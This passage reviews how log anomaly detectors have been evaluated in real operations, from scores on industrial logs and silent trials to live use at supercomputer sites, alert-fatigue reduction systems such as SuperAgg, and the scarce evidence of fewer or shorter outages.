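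Working systems can provide four kinds of evidence about a detector. A score on industrial data shows how it would have done on past logs. In a silent trial, it runs beside the existing monitoring, and engineers check its alarms without relying on them. In live use, engineers act on the alarms. A measured effect on outages would show that failures became rarer or shorter.

Scores on industrial data seem to be the most common kind of evidence, and they include the System A results. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) is a useful example because its data are so unlike the public datasets. It uses two months of logs from one small service that handles roughly a hundred requests a day. The logs had only 170,566 lines but 142 templates, compared with 53 in the paper's parsing of HDFS.

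One evaluation tested DeepLog, LogAnomaly and LogBERT, a transformer that learns from normal logs by filling in hidden templates. In chronological tests, LogAnomaly had an F1 of 0.772 and DeepLog 0.770, and each caught about 85% of the anomalies. LogAnomaly's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.71. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, that recall would satisfy all respondents, and that precision would satisfy 57.7% of them.

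If the company had chosen its detector by F1 on HDFS, it would have picked LogBERT, which scored highest at 0.855 but did badly on the company's own logs. The company's developers had sorted the anomalies in those logs into four types, two involving invalid requests and two involving Redis, a data store the service uses as a cache. DeepLog and LogAnomaly caught every anomaly in three of the types, while LogBERT caught none in those three.

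LogAnomaly's F1 was lower with a random split (0.703) than with the chronological one, so random splits did not raise every score here. The service had few anomalies and the two averages cover different test sets, so the difference may be due to chance.

Operators can also tell little about their daily workload from an F1 score. *DeepParse* (2026) reports both the F1 score and the workload for LogBERT on production logs, before and after a change of parser. The new parser uses a language model to write the text patterns that find variable fields.

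| | F1 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication logs | 0.912 → 0.947 | 147 → 96 |
| Configuration logs | 0.901 → 0.939 | 211 → 123 |

F1 rose by less than four points, but false alarms fell by 35% and 42%. Even with the better parser, someone would have to dismiss 219 false alarms a day. The researchers labelled the anomalies themselves and describe them as easy to recognise, so results might be worse on subtler faults.

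Low precision can be tolerable if alarms are few. *ClouDens* (2026) describes a detector that uses cloud performance measurements instead of logs. It raised about two alerts a day, with 153 false positives over a test period that contained 19 real anomalies. Even if it caught all 19 with one alert each, its precision would be only 11%. That is far below what most survey respondents demanded, but one person could easily check two alerts a day.

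### A year of checking alarms before relying on them

Silent trials are less common. Network engineers reviewed alarms from DeCorus, a detector for data-centre system logs, for 12 months before deciding to use it for production monitoring (*DeCorus*, 2022).

Such a trial has advantages over a test on old logs. Engineers who review an alarm soon after it arrives may still know about ongoing repairs and updates, which logs often omit. A year is also long enough for the log messages to change. But reviewing alarms measures only precision. Estimating recall requires comparing the alarms with a separate record of failures.

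DeCorus's developers tested the detector offline against a record of 300 incidents from six months of production data. Engineers had confirmed that every incident was real. The developers left out incidents they knew the system logs could not reveal, so the test can't measure what share of all failures the detector would catch.

### Nodeinfo on three supercomputers

The detector Nodeinfo is the best-documented case of live use and one of the oldest. By 2008, it was running on the supercomputers Red Storm, Thunderbird and Liberty. Oliner and colleagues built it on the idea that similar computers doing similar work should produce similar logs, so words that come mainly from one node deserve attention.

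Nodeinfo needs neither labels nor a parser. It joins each word to its position in the line, so that "error" as the third word and "error" as the fifth are separate terms. Each term then gets a weight

g = 1 + (1 / log₂ C) · Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where C is the number of nodes and p_c is the share of the term's occurrences that come from node c. With four nodes, a term that only one node writes has a weight of 1. If two nodes write it equally often, the weight is 0.5, and if all four do, it is 0.

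Nodeinfo then scores each nodehour, meaning everything one node writes in an hour:

score = √ Σ (g · log₂ y)²

Here y is how often the term occurs in that nodehour. The logarithm limits the effect of bursts, so that a thousand copies of a term count as about 10 and a million as about 20. (As printed, the formula gives zero for a term that occurs once. Oliner and colleagues' remarks about rare terms fit log₂(y + 1) better, so the printed version is probably a slip.)

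Nodeinfo gives an error zero weight if every node writes it equally often, as can happen when a shared network fails. It is therefore suited to finding one faulty machine among many healthy ones, and operators need other monitoring to catch faults that affect the whole system.

Nodeinfo's weak results on complete logs improved greatly when Oliner and colleagues compared nodes only with others that do the same job. On Liberty, analyzing only the compute nodes raised the best F1 sevenfold, even though every alert on the other nodes then counted as a miss. The other nodes accounted for only 3.9% of the nodehours, but their ordinary messages looked unusual because those nodes do different work.

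In live use, Nodeinfo calculates its weights from a window of recent logs. Windows of up to 90 days worked only slightly better than windows of up to 30, which suggests that these logs changed slowly. A service with weekly software updates might need a shorter window.

Nodeinfo exposed alert categories that the administrators then added to their monitoring, and they called it "a useful diagnostic tool". The change in monitoring is stronger evidence of usefulness than a high F1, because it was made by people who knew the machines. Oliner and colleagues don't report how many alarms the administrators had to read or whether downtime fell.

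### Reducing the number of alerts

People who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this problem on the Next Generation Tianhe supercomputer in *Exploring Hierarchical Patterns for Alert Aggregation in Supercomputers*. Their alerts come from hardware sensors, such as those for temperature and voltage, rather than from log detectors, but the burden on operators is similar.

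The machine produced 3.66 million alerts in 130 days, or about 28,000 a day. It produced more than 200 alerts in half of all ten-minute periods. Of 18 operators surveyed, 12 said they could deal with ten alerts in under ten minutes, and 11 looked only at the more severe levels to cope. The operators spent an average of 2.11 hours a day on alerts, most of which proved unimportant.

The researchers' system, SuperAgg, reduces the alerts in two steps. It first waits ten seconds and drops an alert if the sensor's reading has returned to its previous level. It then looks for alerts that regularly follow others, such as a temperature alert after a voltage alert on a neighbouring board, and shows only the first in each series.

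Together, the steps removed 99.0% of alerts in one dataset and 98.6% in another. At those rates, 28,000 alerts a day would become about 270 to 380, or two or three every ten minutes. To check whether the steps removed important alerts, Yuan and colleagues marked some as important beforehand. The first step kept all of them. Adding the second step removed 0.8% of them in one dataset and 4.1% in the other, but left 15% to 19% fewer alerts overall, so an operator might reasonably prefer the first step alone.

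A five-day live test of SuperAgg produced only comments from operators. Two liked getting fewer alerts, and a third wanted to see the raw alerts behind each remaining one. The test was too short to show whether SuperAgg would hide the first sign of a serious failure.

*AlertGuardian* (2026) reports a longer deployment at an unnamed company, where a filter for alerts from monitoring rules ran for over a year. On one gaming platform, it cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, so a second program, in pilot use for three months, decides for each minute whether an engineer needs to act. Its decisions were 98% accurate, which could mean up to 29 mistakes a day. If engineers needed to act in only 2% of those minutes, a program that never called an engineer would be just as accurate.

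Some of the clearest measurements come from computer security. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists a 2023 system that cut false positives by 53% on a company's logs, as well as DeepCASE, an attention-based LSTM that groups similar sequences of security events so that analysts can judge each group as a whole. DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. However, few of the survey's 87 core studies have field evidence of this kind.

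### When people check the alarms

Asking an expert to confirm each alarm doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation* (Kim, Locke and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12 months of work with a company whose software tracks manufacturers' use of chemicals, and on interviews with eight people there, including managers and environmental scientists. The anomalies were in figures that customers had entered, but several of the validation problems also apply to logs.

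In one of their examples, a customer enters the value 1.5 on three successive days and then once a week. If a weekly entry is spread over the days of the week, it becomes about 0.3 a day and looks too low. If entries are added up by week, the first three total 4.5 and look too high. One expert saw no anomaly because every entry was 1.5, as it should be. The length of a log window can cause the same kind of disagreement because it affects what looks unusual.

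When experts couldn't explain an anomaly, they asked why the model had flagged it and risked accepting the model's explanation without question. Kim and colleagues warn that the model may then be trained on labels its own output had influenced. They report this from one project and don't measure how often it happened. The opposite mistake is just as dangerous for a detector that learns from reported false alarms, as DeepLog does, because an operator who wrongly dismisses a real fault trains it to ignore that fault.

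Approval ratings are hard to interpret because an engineer under pressure might accept a plausible explanation that later turns out to be wrong. LogPilot, which searches logs for the cause of an alert, analysed more than 3,500 alerts on 12 services of the cloud provider Volcano Engine in June and July 2025. *LogPilot* (2025) states that users accepted 84.21% of the system's reports. Checking those reports against the eventual repairs would be more convincing.

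Voluntary feedback also leaves out the opinions of users who don't respond. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that support staff have used on customers' logs for 70 software products since March 2024. Users gave feedback on 565 tickets, or 23.5% of the total, and the researchers suspect that dissatisfied users were more likely to respond.

### Effects on repair times and outages

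The closest thing to a measured effect on outages comes from Bian Que, a system of AI agents that helps engineers run online services. *Bian Que* (2026) compares the month before its introduction with the six months after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, relative to before | 100 | 25 |
| Share that needed no action | 80% | 15% |
| Alerts that needed no action | 80 | about 4 |
| Alerts that needed action | 20 | about 21 |
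| Average time to repair, relative to before | 100 | under 50 |

The last two rows of alert counts follow from the first two. They are encouraging because the number of useful alerts stayed about the same while nearly all the useless ones disappeared. Bian Que also identified the root cause correctly for 80% of alerts.

The comparison has no control group, though. If the month before was unusually bad, repair times would have improved anyway, and the company may have made other changes during the following six months. The repair times also cover only problems that set off an alert. A fairer test would introduce the system on a randomly chosen half of the services first and compare all their outages with those of the other half.

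No known study has done this for a log anomaly detector, or has otherwise shown that one made outages rarer or shorter.

### Who reports the results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who built the tool or work with its users. Stearley, one of Nodeinfo's developers, worked at Sandia, where the supercomputers ran. The only one of the 36 papers that offers an explanatory report has similar ties. Its authors came from Tsinghua University, the monitoring vendor BizSeer and China Everbright Bank, according to the programme of ESEC/FSE (2021), a software engineering conference.

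Such ties are hard to avoid because outsiders rarely get access to production logs or to the engineers who read them. But the ties give researchers reasons to choose a favourable baseline or to publish only the deployments that went well. The survey of security alerts covers systems that some of its authors built. Its other authors graded the evidence for those systems, which was a sensible way to handle the conflict.

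Reports of failed deployments are much harder to find. None of these papers describes a log detector that operators tried and then withdrew, and a company has little reason to publish such a report. The closest evidence is a comment that Ma and colleagues collected from a respondent who had come to rely less on a tool because every false alarm meant extra time on manual analysis.
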